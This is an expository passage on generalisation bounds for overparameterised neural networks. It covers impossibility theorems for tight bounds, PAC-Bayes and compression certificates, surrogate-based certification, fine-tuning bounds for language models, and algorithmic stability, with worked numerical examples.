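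The theorem applies in the overparameterised setting, which Gastpar and colleagues define as one where n examples are too few to learn the class, meaning that whichever algorithm the developer picks, there is some distribution on which it too often returns a poor model. This definition does not depend on the number of parameters. The one-parameter family of sine rules from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David is overparameterised at every sample size, because its VC dimension is infinite. Adding a million weights that the network always multiplies by zero does not affect whether a class is overparameterised.

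The example network, with its 50,000 training images, easily meets the first theorem's condition that n is at most half the VC dimension. The condition requires a VC dimension of at least 100,000, which means that the network can label some set of 100,000 images in every possible way. Zhang and colleagues showed that a two-layer network can do this with only about 203,000 weights, if we ignore rounding, and the example network has 10 million.

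### Two learners with the same data and the same model

Gastpar and colleagues study classes of VC dimension d with at most d/2 training examples. They prove that every estimator is off by at least about 1/8 for about half of the pairs of algorithm and distribution they consider.

Suppose the hypothesis class can produce every possible assignment of two labels to a set of 100,000 images. A separate coin toss determines each image's true label, and D is the uniform distribution over the images. A training set of 50,000 draws from D contains at most half of the images, and usually fewer because some are drawn more than once.

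Two learners each start with a built-in guess about the label of every image in the collection. Each returns a model that gives the observed label for images in the training set and the guessed label for all the others. The lucky learner's guesses happen to match every true label, while the unlucky learner's guesses come from a separate series of coin tosses.

Both learners fit the training set exactly, and their models' answers on the other images look as random as the training labels. Any particular combination of training set and model is equally probable under either learner, so no calculation from them can determine which learner was used. But the lucky learner's model has a population risk of 0, while the unlucky learner's model errs on about half of the images it hasn't seen. Those images make up at least half of the collection, so its risk is at least about 1/4. Any estimate of the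 risk is therefore off by at least about 1/8 for one of the two learners.

Unlike Bartlett and Long's argument, this one works without label noise. It also gets stronger as the class grows. If the collection contains five million images, 50,000 draws leave at least 99 percent of them unseen. The unlucky learner's risk is then close to 1/2, and any single estimate is off by nearly 1/4 for one of the two learners.

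### Learning well and knowing it

This argument depends on the estimator having no information about which algorithm produced the model. A developer who knew the learner's built-in guess could compare it with the training labels, and would find that it matched all of them for the lucky learner but only about half for the unlucky one. Since developers know their own training procedure, Gastpar and colleagues also consider bounds that may depend on the algorithm.

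In the overparameterised setting, if an algorithm achieves good accuracy on certain distributions, then provably no generalisation bound can be uniformly tight for it. An algorithm that learns from too few examples must prefer some rules over others that fit equally well. It succeeds when the preferred rule is the true one, but the same data could have come from a distribution for which that rule is wrong. The size of the unavoidable error depends on how hard it is to tell samples from these distributions apart.

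Parity functions make the trade-off small enough to work out by hand. A parity function selects some positions in a string of bits and answers 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. Otherwise it answers 0. Take strings of three bits, with all eight equally likely, and suppose the developer knows that the true rule is a parity. The training set has two examples: 100 has the label 1, and 010 has the label 0. The first position must therefore be selected and the second must not be, but the third could go either way. Two rules fit:

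- the label is the first bit;
- the label is 1 if exactly one of the first and third bits is 1.

The rules agree on the four strings that end in 0 and disagree on the four that end in 1.

Suppose the algorithm prefers parities that use few bits, so it returns the first bit as its rule. That rule's population risk is 0 if it is the true rule and 1/2 if the other rule is true. If the two rules were equally likely before the labels were observed, they are equally likely afterward, since both predict those labels. Even with full knowledge of the algorithm, no estimate of the risk can guarantee an error below 1/4, because an estimate of 1/4 is off by 1/4 in either case and any other estimate is off by more in one of them.

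Another algorithm stores the two examples and answers 0 for every other string. Under either rule, four of the eight strings have the label 1, and the algorithm has stored one of them. It errs on the other three, so the developer knows that its risk is exactly 3/8 whichever rule is true. The algorithm that prefers short parities has a lower average risk, 1/4, but the developer can't tell whether it has succeeded this time.

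Gastpar and colleagues prove the corresponding result for parities on longer strings, where no estimator can guarantee an error below 1/4. They extend it to linear functions over finite fields, such as the numbers 0 to 10 with sums and products that wrap around after 10. In this field, two different linear functions agree on only one input in 11, so a wrong one has a population risk of 10/11. The estimate can therefore be off by about 0.45, the midpoint between 0 and 10/11. By comparison, always answering 0.5 without looking at the data would never be off by more than 0.5.

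The difficulty can persist even when only one parity fits the examples, because the true labels might not follow a parity at all. If no string in a set of thirty 30-bit examples is a sum of others, exactly one parity fits the set whatever the labels are, even if they are coin tosses. The fitted parity then has a risk of 0 if the true rule is a parity and about 1/2 if the labels are coin tosses. Ten further random examples would nearly settle which is the case, because coin-toss labels would match the fitted parity on all ten with a probability of only about one in 1,000. For parities, then, there is only a narrow range of sample sizes at which a learner can succeed without the developer being able to confirm it.

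Being unable to estimate the risk is different from being unable to learn. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, point out that standard proofs of unlearnability show that the error is high with high probability. A developer who knows this already has a good estimate of the error. Estimation is hard when the algorithm sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on data that look the same.

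### What the theorems rule out

The first theorem covers every bound that one can calculate from the training set and the trained model. These include bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, the size of the weights, sharpness, or the margin between the model's top two label scores, as well as PAC-Bayes bounds, which compare what the model learned with a distribution fixed in advance. The trade-off instead covers bounds that use properties of the training procedure, such as its algorithmic stability.

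Each of these bounds can be true, and can even be tight on a particular network. A description-length bound, for example, is vacuous for both learners above, because each returns a model with random-looking answers for 100,000 images, which takes about 100,000 bits to describe. The bound is far too high for the lucky learner, but it could not be much lower without being wrong for the unlucky one.

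If the true labels instead followed a simple rule, and training returned a model with a 500-bit description that fitted all 50,000 examples, the version of the bound for exact fits would limit the risk to 0.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. This guarantee holds for every distribution, so the developer need not assume that the true rule is simple. The developer would need such an assumption only to predict, before training, that the bound will be small.

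The most natural objection to the theorems is that the bad cases, such as photographs labelled by coin toss, may never occur in practice. This is a sound defence of a bound that is valid everywhere and small for the networks people actually train, even if it is loose for random labels. It gives less support to an estimate that is accurate only on typical data, because the user has to know that the data are typical and, in the hard cases, cannot establish this from the training set.

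Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a tight bound requires assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm, though they acknowledge that their results have other interpretations. On their interpretation, anyone proposing a bound for neural networks that is meant to be tight should specify the distributions or algorithms for which it is tight. Good results on a few image datasets are not enough to identify them.

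Ebtekar and colleagues count these theorems among the "meaningful negative results" on overfitting, and show that choosing a small class of models does not remove the need for such an assumption. In their example of a function on the numbers 0 to 18, where all arithmetic wraps around after 18, the three observed values fit both the rule f(x) = x and the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9. The first rule belongs to the class of straight lines and the second to a class of cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², and each class has 361 members.

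Both classes are much smaller than the class of all cubics, which has 130,321 members, so learning theory gives each a smaller bound on the generalisation gap. But if the true rule is the line, the special cubics will fit most larger samples badly, and the reverse holds if the true rule is the cubic. A small class makes the training error a reliable estimate of the population risk but does not ensure that the training error is low.

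The theorems do not apply to evaluation on a validation set, a set of labelled examples that the training procedure never uses. Testing on fresh images would quickly distinguish the two learners, because a model with a risk of 1/4 would have less than a one in a trillion chance of classifying all of a hundred fresh images correctly.

The theorem still applies to the combined sample of 50,000 training images and 10,000 validation images if the estimator has to work for every algorithm, including those that train on all 60,000. But here the estimator only has to work for an algorithm that ignores the validation images. The developer can enforce this assumption about the algorithm, though the model then learns nothing from those images.

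### Which algorithms admit tight bounds

The trade-off leaves open which algorithms fall on which side of it. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, study this question when the algorithm and the family of possible distributions are known. They draw a distribution at random from this family and ask how often an estimator is accurate, so a failure can no longer depend on one specially chosen distribution.

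The paper's first negative result applies to classes of sufficiently large VC dimension d and samples of at most √d/10 examples. Every such class contains a set F of models that makes performance hard to estimate for any algorithm that returns a member of F whenever one fits the data. For a suitable family of distributions that members of F label perfectly, every estimator of the algorithm's performance is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6.

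The sample-size condition is much stricter than the earlier theorem's limit of d/2. The example network's VC dimension is at most 320 million, so the result covers training sets of at most about 1,800 images. The network would need a VC dimension of 250 billion for the result to cover 50,000 images. Gastpar and colleagues list sample sizes well above √d but well below d as an open problem.

A second result replaces VC dimension with a condition on the preferred models. F must contain roughly 2ⁿ models, where n is the sample size, and any two of them must agree on about half of all inputs, as different parities do. Each training label then rules out about half of the remaining models, so after n labels, about one model besides the true one remains on average. For an algorithm that prefers F, every estimator is off by nearly 1/4 with probability at least 0.16. This condition could also hold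 for the example network, but only if gradient descent preferred such a set of about 2^50,000 models, and we cannot tell from the network's size whether it does.

A tight bound does exist for every algorithm whose loss hardly changes when a block of training examples is removed. The developer can remove k examples, retrain on the rest and test the new model on those k. If removing them barely changes the population risk, the test result is also a good estimate for the model trained on all the examples. In the three-bit example, by contrast, an algorithm that prefers short parities can change its answer on half of all strings when one example is removed.

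Gastpar and colleagues also relate whether a tight bound exists to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss, which measures how much the population risk still varies among the distributions that could have produced the training set. In the three-bit example, the risk is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so the variance is 1/16 and the typical estimation error is 1/4. The algorithm that stores its examples has a variance of zero. However, calculating the variance requires a list of the possible distributions and their probabilities, and nobody has such a list for photographs.

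### Extensions in 2026

Feldman and colleagues treat the problem as a special case of estimating the probability of an event that was chosen by looking at the sample. For a trained classifier, the event is that it misclassifies the next example. They judge an estimator by its mean squared error under the worst-case distribution.

Their simplest impossibility proof amounts to a new version of the problem with many coins. Suppose 1,024 fair coins and one two-headed coin are arranged in random order. Somebody tosses each coin ten times, selects the first one with the most heads, and tries to estimate that coin's true probability of heads. The two-headed coin lands heads every time, and there is about a 37 percent chance that exactly one fair coin does too. In that case, the selected coin is equally likely to be either of the two, so its true probability of heads is equally likely to be 1 or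 1/2. The best estimate is 3/4, which is off by 1/4 either way. Averaged over all samples, the mean squared error is at least 1/64 for any estimator.

That construction needs an enormous number of possible inputs, but Feldman and colleagues give another that needs only 2n², where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples this is five billion inputs, far fewer than the number of possible colour images. When the number of possible inputs is much smaller than n, the training error is an accurate estimate of the true error. For numbers of inputs between these two, it is unknown whether good performance can be certified from the training data alone.

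The same work also has a positive result for some models that fit their training data exactly. Suppose a developer trains a simple base classifier and adds a table with the correct label of every training example it gets wrong. The combined model has a training error of zero, which is useless as an estimate of its population risk. It errs on a new input only if the base classifier is wrong about that input and the table doesn't contain it. Feldman and colleagues estimate the probability of such an error as the share of training examples that the base classifier gets wrong and occur exactly once in the training set. If the base classifier gets 3,000 of 50,000 examples wrong and 2,900 of these occur once, the estimate is 5.8 percent.

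This estimate is accurate under every distribution, provided that each input has one correct label and the base classifier comes from a class whose VC dimension d is small compared with n. Its mean squared error is at most a constant times d·ln(en/d)/n, where e is about 2.718. With d = 100 and n = 50,000, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.12 times the square root of the constant, which is unspecified. The theorem guarantees that the estimate improves with more data, but it does not certify performance precisely at this sample size.

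The method's error estimate can be wrong even when the base classifier has a low generalisation gap. Feldman and colleagues construct a base classifier whose training error accurately estimates its risk, and for which the combined model makes no errors, yet under one distribution the method often gives an error estimate of about 37 percent. In this case, the base classifier's errors depend too closely on which examples are in the sample.

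Ordinary neural networks also memorise unusual training examples, but typically not in a separate table. The example network classifies all 50,000 training examples correctly, and the developer has no base classifier whose mistakes they could count.

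## Bounds from compressibility and PAC-Bayes

Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds hold for every network but are small only for some, which the impossibility theorems allow. Classical bounds add a penalty for the whole class of models that training could have returned, while these bounds add one for the model it did return. That penalty depends on the length of the model's description or its distance from a guess made before anyone saw the data.

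### A separate penalty for each model

In the countable-hypothesis bound in Wilson's argument, a model with a large prior weight P(h) has a small penalty. PAC-Bayes extends this idea from single models to probability distributions over models. The developer fixes one distribution, the prior P, before seeing the data. Training then produces another, the posterior Q, which may depend on the data in any way. The developer draws a new model from Q for each prediction.

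Let R(Q) and Rₙ(Q) be the average population risk and training error of models drawn from Q. Bazinet and colleagues give the bound in a form that David McAllester proved and Andreas Maurer tightened. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ Rₙ(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is zero when training leaves the prior unchanged. If P is spread evenly over a million models and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. If Q is spread evenly over a thousand of those models, it is 6.9. A developer who can accept any of a thousand equally good models therefore has a smaller penalty than one who needs a particular model.

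The compression bound follows from a special choice of Q and P. If Q puts all its probability on one model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the PAC-Bayes bound becomes the countable-hypothesis bound apart from a slightly larger logarithmic term. It remains to choose a prior that favours short descriptions. Suppose that a code, which the developer fixed in advance, describes h in C(h) bits. There are 2ᶜ strings of C bits, so a weight of 2^(−C) for each string would give every length a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Dividing each weight by C² makes the sum finite, at the cost of adding 2·ln C to the penalty. This extra term pays for telling the decoder where the description ends. Up to a negligible constant, the result is

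R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √( (C(h)·ln 2 + 2·ln C(h) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

C(h) excludes anything the developer fixed before seeing the data, such as the network's design, the random numbers that set its starting weights and the program that decodes the description. The bound holds for all describable models at once, so it applies however the developer found h. A developer can train a huge network, compress it by trial and error and compute the bound for the most favourable result.

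### The budget for 50,000 images

For the example network, a gap of at most 0.10 requires the expression under the square root to be at most 0.01. With 50,000 images, the numerator can then be at most 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to about 1,440 bits. Subtracting the two logarithmic terms leaves 1,417 bits at 95 percent confidence.

The finite-class bound gave nearly the same bit budget, but it applied to the whole class, so the developer would have been limited to fewer than 45 weights. Here training can use all 10 million weights, and only the final model must have a short description. But the stored weights take up 320 million bits, so they must be compressed by a factor of more than 200,000. The budget has room for about 600 numbers with five possible values each.

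The guarantee is better than 0.10 if the compressed model makes few training errors, because the square-root formula simplifies a tighter bound. The original bound limits the divergence kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), where q is the training error and p the population risk. A numerator of 1,000 limits this divergence to 1,000/50,000 = 0.02. The population risk is then at most 2 percent if the training error is zero. If the training error is 5 percent, the population risk is at most 10.6 percent, whereas the square-root formula gives 15 percent.

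So 1,440 bits would be enough for a strong guarantee if the short model still fitted the training images well. Experiments have to show whether real networks can be described this way, and the first convincing answers came from networks with random weights.

### Networks with random weights

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They used a two-class version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They note that bounds based on the VC dimension are vacuous on this dataset for a fully connected network with as few as 72 units in its first layer.

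Their prior gives each weight a Gaussian distribution around a centre fixed in advance, and their posterior gives each weight its own Gaussian. For one weight, let the prior have centre w₀ and variance λ, and let the posterior have centre w and variance s². The weight then contributes

½ · ( s²/λ + (w − w₀)²/λ − 1 + ln(λ/s²) )

to the divergence. A weight that stays at its centre and can vary as freely as under the prior contributes nothing. One that stays at its centre but tolerates only a thousandth of the prior's spread contributes about 6.4. The budget of 1,000 for the example network would cover about 155 such weights, so nearly all of the 10 million would have to tolerate large random changes. This is why the bound rewards flat minima, which are regions where many different settings of the weights fit the data about equally well.

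Dziugaite and Roy first trained a network in the ordinary way. They then started from its weights and used gradient descent to adjust the centres and variances of the posterior, minimising the sum of a smooth version of the training error and the PAC-Bayes penalty. The best λ was not known in advance, so they chose it from a list fixed beforehand and divided δ among its entries. An earlier method by Langford and Caruana measured how far each weight could move on its own before the training error rose. Most single weights in a large network hardly affect the error, so that method could not identify which weights mattered together.

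The bounds were between 16 and 22 percent for several network designs, while bounds computed from held-out data were around 3 percent. This showed that a large trained network can lie in a region of good networks wide enough to imply generalisation. But the guarantee covers only the network that redraws its weights for every prediction, so it limits the average error of randomly perturbed copies, not the error of the network at the centre of the perturbations.

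Taking a majority vote among many networks drawn from Q on each input removes the randomness. The vote can be wrong only if at least half of the draws are wrong, so its risk is at most 2·R(Q). Bounds of 16 to 22 percent on R(Q) therefore become bounds of 32 to 44 percent on the vote's risk. These are still below 50 percent, but they apply to the vote and again not to the network the developer trained.

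Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, considerably reduced the gap between bound and test error. They trained with approximations of the PAC-Bayes bound that are tighter when errors are rare. They also learned the prior's centre from part of the training set and used only the remaining examples to compute the certificate, so the prior was still independent of the examples in the bound. Their certificates were non-vacuous on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The new approximations gave tighter certificates on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the training error there remained large.

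*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) gives tighter explicit formulas for different ranges of training error and a way to minimise the certificate itself during training.

Learning the prior from data, however, changes what the bound measures. When Bazinet and colleagues applied the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, they trained an ordinary network on 60 or 70 percent of their CIFAR-10 training data and used it as the centre of the prior. The divergence between posterior and prior was then only 1.6 on average. Almost all the learning had happened on the data used for the prior, and the remaining data, on which the bound was computed, served mainly to test the result. The certificate of 14 percent was valid but is weak evidence that the whole course of training was compressible.

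### Short descriptions

Another line of work shortens the description of a single network. Bazinet and colleagues trace it to Zhou and colleagues, who in 2019 measured a network's complexity by the length of its code. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues added a prior that favours every kind of short description and a more effective compression method.

The compression has three steps. The developer first draws a few hundred random directions in the space of weights, using a seed fixed in advance. Training moves the network only along these directions, so a few hundred coordinates determine all the weights. The developer then rounds each coordinate to one of a few allowed values. Finally, arithmetic coding gives shorter codes to more frequent values. The description contains only the coded coordinates and the list of allowed values, because anyone with the seed can regenerate the directions.

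In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to language model pretraining. They combined random directions with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. They also adapted the bound to the usual loss for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the next word. The bound requires a loss with an upper limit, which this one lacks, so they mixed a little of the uniform distribution into each prediction. The bounds were non-vacuous, but compressing the weights this far made the language models considerably worse.

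A prompt is an even shorter description. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for prompts that would make a language model recognise hate speech. They left the model's weights unchanged, so only the text of the prompt was learned. Their prior was the probability that a language model gives to that text after a short introduction to the task. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a penalty ln(1/P) of 17.4, or 25 bits. The resulting bound on the error was 47 percent at 90 percent confidence, and the test error was 11 percent.

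Without the introduction, the search found a different prompt, with a penalty of 44.5 and a bound of 88 percent. A search for accuracy alone produced a long prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics. It had a penalty of 83.3 and a bound above 100 percent, although its test error was only 14 percent. These prompts performed similarly on new data, so the bounds differed mainly because of how probable each prompt was under the prior and how much data the search had used to test it. Even the best bound was only slightly below the 50 percent error expected from guessing between two labels.

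### Fine-tuning with a few thousand bits

A developer can also apply a compression bound to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to a particular task. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) study a common fine-tuning method in which the model writes answers to problems, a program checks each answer, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The program might compare a number with the known solution or run unit tests on code.

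Language models usually choose their words at random, with probabilities that depend on the fine-tuned model. This complicates the bound because the randomness in the measured accuracy has a different distribution for each model in the class. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model with the Gumbel-max method. For each position in the answer, they draw a random number from the fixed Gumbel distribution for every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. They then divide the model's scores by the sampling temperature, add the random numbers, and choose the token with the highest total. This produces each token with exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling.

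Once somebody has drawn the random numbers, the answer is a fixed function of the problem, the numbers and the model. Neither the problems nor the numbers depend on the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each model separately, and the usual division of δ covers all of them. For n problems with k answers each, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every fine-tuned model h satisfies

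accuracy(h) ≥ measured accuracy(h) − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (C(h)·ln 2 + 2·ln C(h) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

The additional factor accounts for the random choice of answers. With 64 answers per problem, it increases the penalty by one eighth.

C(h) is the length of the description of the update, which is the difference between the fine-tuned model and the pretrained one. To keep it short, Zhu and colleagues first fine-tune a "teacher" with an ordinary LoRA update, which is too long for a useful bound. They then train a "student" with a far smaller update to imitate the teacher. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token, whereas the checker provides only one verdict per answer. The pretrained model, Qwen3.5-4B, has about four billion weights. The student's update changes 249 of its weight matrices using 16 adjustable numbers for each, or 3,984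 in total, and the final step rounds each number to one of five allowed values. Searching for a good teacher and student does not lengthen the description, but choosing among ten rounding schemes adds four bits.

The table shows the sizes of the updates and training sets. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 of the training problems, which adds 2.2 percentage points to each penalty at 95 percent confidence. The last column uses their formula with this addition.

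| Task | Training problems | Length of update (bits) | Total penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The certified accuracies are therefore 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracies, but 9 to 51 points above the pretrained model's accuracy, so the certificates show that fine-tuning taught the model something that carries over to new problems. The large training sets are essential. With only 50,000 problems, the programming update would have a penalty of about 15 points before the allowance for random answers and the smaller sample.

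Imitating a teacher also made a large difference. Training the small update directly with the checker's rewards gave bounds that were 15 percent lower on average, and an ordinary LoRA update to the same model gave vacuous bounds. The students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy. A developer who accepts this loss can deploy the student, so that the certificate applies to the deployed model.

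The bound contains no penalty for the four billion pretrained weights because they are part of the decoder, which the developer has to fix before drawing the training problems. The pretrained model must therefore be independent of those problems. If it had already memorised the answers to all 456,285 mathematics problems, this assumption would be false. An empty update would then give perfect measured accuracy, and the formula would give a lower bound of nearly perfect accuracy on new problems, however badly the model did on them.

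This is a practical concern because the training sets combine public collections of problems, and language models learn from large amounts of public text. Zhu and colleagues list two limitations: the bounds require the deployed model to face the same distribution of problems, and nobody has shown that short updates are enough for much larger models. They do not list overlap between the pretraining text and the fine-tuning problems. A developer would need records of the pretraining data, or problems written after pretraining ended, to rule out this overlap.

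### From the stand-in to the original network

The main objection to these certificates is that they apply to models with random weights, short descriptions or small updates, while developers usually want to deploy a different kind of model.

Bazinet and colleagues answer this objection with a short argument. Let f be the original network and h a simpler surrogate. Whenever f is wrong and h is right, the two give different answers, so

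R(f) ≤ R(h) + P( f(x) ≠ h(x) ).

An existing bound limits the first term. To estimate the second, the developer runs both models on m new inputs and counts the disagreements, which requires no labels. An exact binomial calculation then gives the largest disagreement rate compatible with this count at the chosen confidence. The original network can have any design and training procedure, as long as it was not trained on the m inputs.

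The developer of the example network could use the 10,000 held-back images, without their labels, to measure how often the network and its surrogate disagree. Suppose that they disagree on 1,000 of these images and that a compression bound limits the surrogate's risk to 15 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the two models disagree on at most 10.5 percent of all images. The original network's risk is then at most the sum of the two bounds, 25.5 percent. Each bound could fail with a probability of 5 percent, so the combined confidence is 90 percent.

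Bazinet and colleagues tested the method on a small convolutional network for MNIST and on ResNet18, a widely used image network, for CIFAR-10. One of the several types of surrogate they used comes from sample compression, which describes a model by a subset of the training examples that suffices to reproduce it. The Pick-To-Learn algorithm builds up such a subset during training. Naming 100 out of 50,000 examples takes about 1,036 bits, so the penalty again depends on description length. Another type, the "random subset", is a network trained on randomly chosen examples and tested on the others. All the bounds below hold with 99 percent confidence.

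| Basis of the bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Short description | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Partition of the inputs, no surrogate | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Size of the weights, no surrogate | over 100 million % | over 10²¹ % |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The surrogate bounds are by far the best in the table, and they apply to the original, unmodified network. However, the tightest one, from the random-subset surrogate, relies on labelled examples that the surrogate did not train on, not on compressibility. This is the same as an ordinary test. Testing the CIFAR-10 network directly on 9,000 new labelled images would have bounded its error at about 6.4 percent.

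The short-description surrogates also depend heavily on earlier training. Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on 20 percent of MNIST or half of CIFAR-10, and then described only the later changes to it, in 30 to 40 bytes. On CIFAR-10, the best bound came from changes that improved the network little or not at all, so the second half of the data served mostly as a test set.

The inequality also gives a loose bound when the surrogate is less accurate than the original. If the surrogate errs on 15 percent of inputs and the original on 6 percent, they must disagree on at least 9 percent, so the bound cannot fall below 15 + 9 = 24 percent, even with unlimited data. In general, it cannot fall below 2R(h) − R(f). The figures were similar for the short-description surrogate on CIFAR-10, which had a test error of 15 percent. Its own certificate was 20 percent, and the allowance for disagreement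 added another 15 points.

A tight certificate for the original therefore requires a surrogate that is nearly as accurate. If one exists, the developer could often deploy it instead and avoid the extra term. The method is most useful when the original has some other advantage over the surrogate, or when unlabelled inputs are much easier to obtain than labels. On MNIST, using more than one or two thousand unlabelled images hardly improved the bound.

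The language models DistilBERT and GPT-2 were harder to certify. Bazinet and colleagues fine-tuned both to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They then trained surrogates that could be described in about two kilobytes to imitate the fine-tuned models, using both labelled and unlabelled reviews. Because the surrogates had learned from the unlabelled reviews, the bound included the penalty for description length twice, once for the surrogate's risk and once for its disagreement with the fine-tuned model.

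The reported bounds are for the Huber loss, which here measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true label and cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT's bound was 0.059, compared with a measured loss of 0.012, and GPT-2's was 0.152, compared with 0.010. A model that gave both labels a probability of one half for every review would have a loss of 0.08, so GPT-2's bound is worse than the loss from guessing, although it is below the maximum. Both models' bounds on the share of wrong answers were below 50 percent.

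The disagreement term can be useful even when neither model has a certificate. Developers often round a network's weights to make it faster and smaller. Bazinet and colleagues compared the answers of the original and rounded models on new reviews and showed that rounding to four bits changed the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points. Confidence in the accuracy of one model can therefore extend to the other, though the guarantee doesn't establish that either is accurate.

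The surrogate method gives a valid way to certify the original network, but it does not show that the original is compressible. Its best results on images come mostly from data that the surrogate did not need for learning. For the example network, a compression certificate would be informative if someone found a description of about 1,440 bits that still classified the images well. Published results come close to this only by starting from a model that had already learned most of the task from other data.

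### Counting features instead of weights

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, look for simplicity in a language model's internal activity instead of its weights. A sparse autoencoder expresses one layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They record which P of the dictionary's m features ever become active on a sample of text. The penalty then depends on the number of ways to choose P features out of m, whose logarithm is at most P·ln(em/P), where e is about 2.718.

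For Gemma-2B, a model with two billion weights, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 13.6 bits per token, and the measured loss is 6.4. Random guessing would give 18.0, so the bound is non-vacuous. But the selection of features was hardly sparse, since 16,001 of the 16,384 were active. The formula for the number of possible selections is also very loose when so many features are active. It gives 16,380 for the logarithm of that number, while the exact value is about 1,810. Using the exact value would reduce the penalty for choosing features from 6.5 bits to about 2.2. If the developer allowed all 16,384 features, there would be only one possible selection and no such penalty.

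The penalty therefore reflects the decision to search for a subset of features more than any property of the language model. The model and the autoencoder were fixed before the evaluation text was drawn, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the model's average loss on that text. For 70,000 sequences, the margin is less than 0.1 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this direct bound is tighter, but defend theirs as an explanation of why the model generalises. Their penalty does not depend on how the two billion weights were learned, so the bound does little to explain this.

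## Bounds from verified stability of training

A generalisation bound can also start from the training procedure instead of the trained model. Algorithmic stability measures how little replacing one training example changes the procedure's result. Ebtekar and colleagues call it probably the only other widely used technique for proving generalisation bounds, and it can work where uniform convergence fails.

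### Three definitions and a short proof

Let A(S) be the model that the procedure A returns from the training set S, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the same set with a new example z′ in place of the i-th one. The loss of a model h on an example z is ℓ(h, z). Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, work with three measures:

- *Uniform stability* is the largest possible change in loss, |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)|, over all training sets, replacements and test examples z.
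- *Data-dependent uniform stability* averages this change over training sets drawn from D, but still takes the worst replacement and the worst test example.
- *On-average stability* also averages over the replacement z′, which doubles as the test example. It is the average of ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′) for the position i where this is largest. In other words, it measures how much the loss on an example falls when that example joins the training set.

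A stable procedure has a small generalisation gap on average. The population risk of A(S) is its average loss on the new example z′. Since z′ and the i-th example zᵢ are independent draws from D, swapping them changes no probabilities, so the average loss of A(S) on its own example zᵢ equals the average loss of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on its own example z′. Subtracting the second from the first gives

E[ R(A(S)) − Rₙ(A(S)) ] = (1/n) · Σᵢ E[ ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′) ].

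No term on the right exceeds the on-average stability, or the uniform stability. The size of the model does not appear anywhere.

Uniform stability requires a graded loss, such as squared error. Under zero-one loss, replacing a training example either leaves the loss on a given input unchanged or changes it by 1, so any deterministic procedure that learns from its data has a uniform stability of 1.

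### The gap of a single model

The identity above concerns an average over training sets, and a user has only one. For a loss between 0 and L and uniform stability γ, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved the best known rate for a single training set. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(A(S)) − Rₙ(A(S))| ≤ C · ( γ · ln n · ln(1/δ) + L · √( ln(1/δ)/n ) ),

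where C is an unspecified constant. The older bound, from 2002, multiplied γ by about √n. Its explicit form appears in Feldman and Vondrak (2018), *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. With 50,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and 95 percent confidence, it gives a gap of 0.027 if γ is 1/n. If γ is 1/√n, or 0.0045, it gives 4.9, which is vacuous. Feldman and Vondrak point out that several standard procedures reach their best accuracy only when γ is about 1/√n, so the improvement matters.

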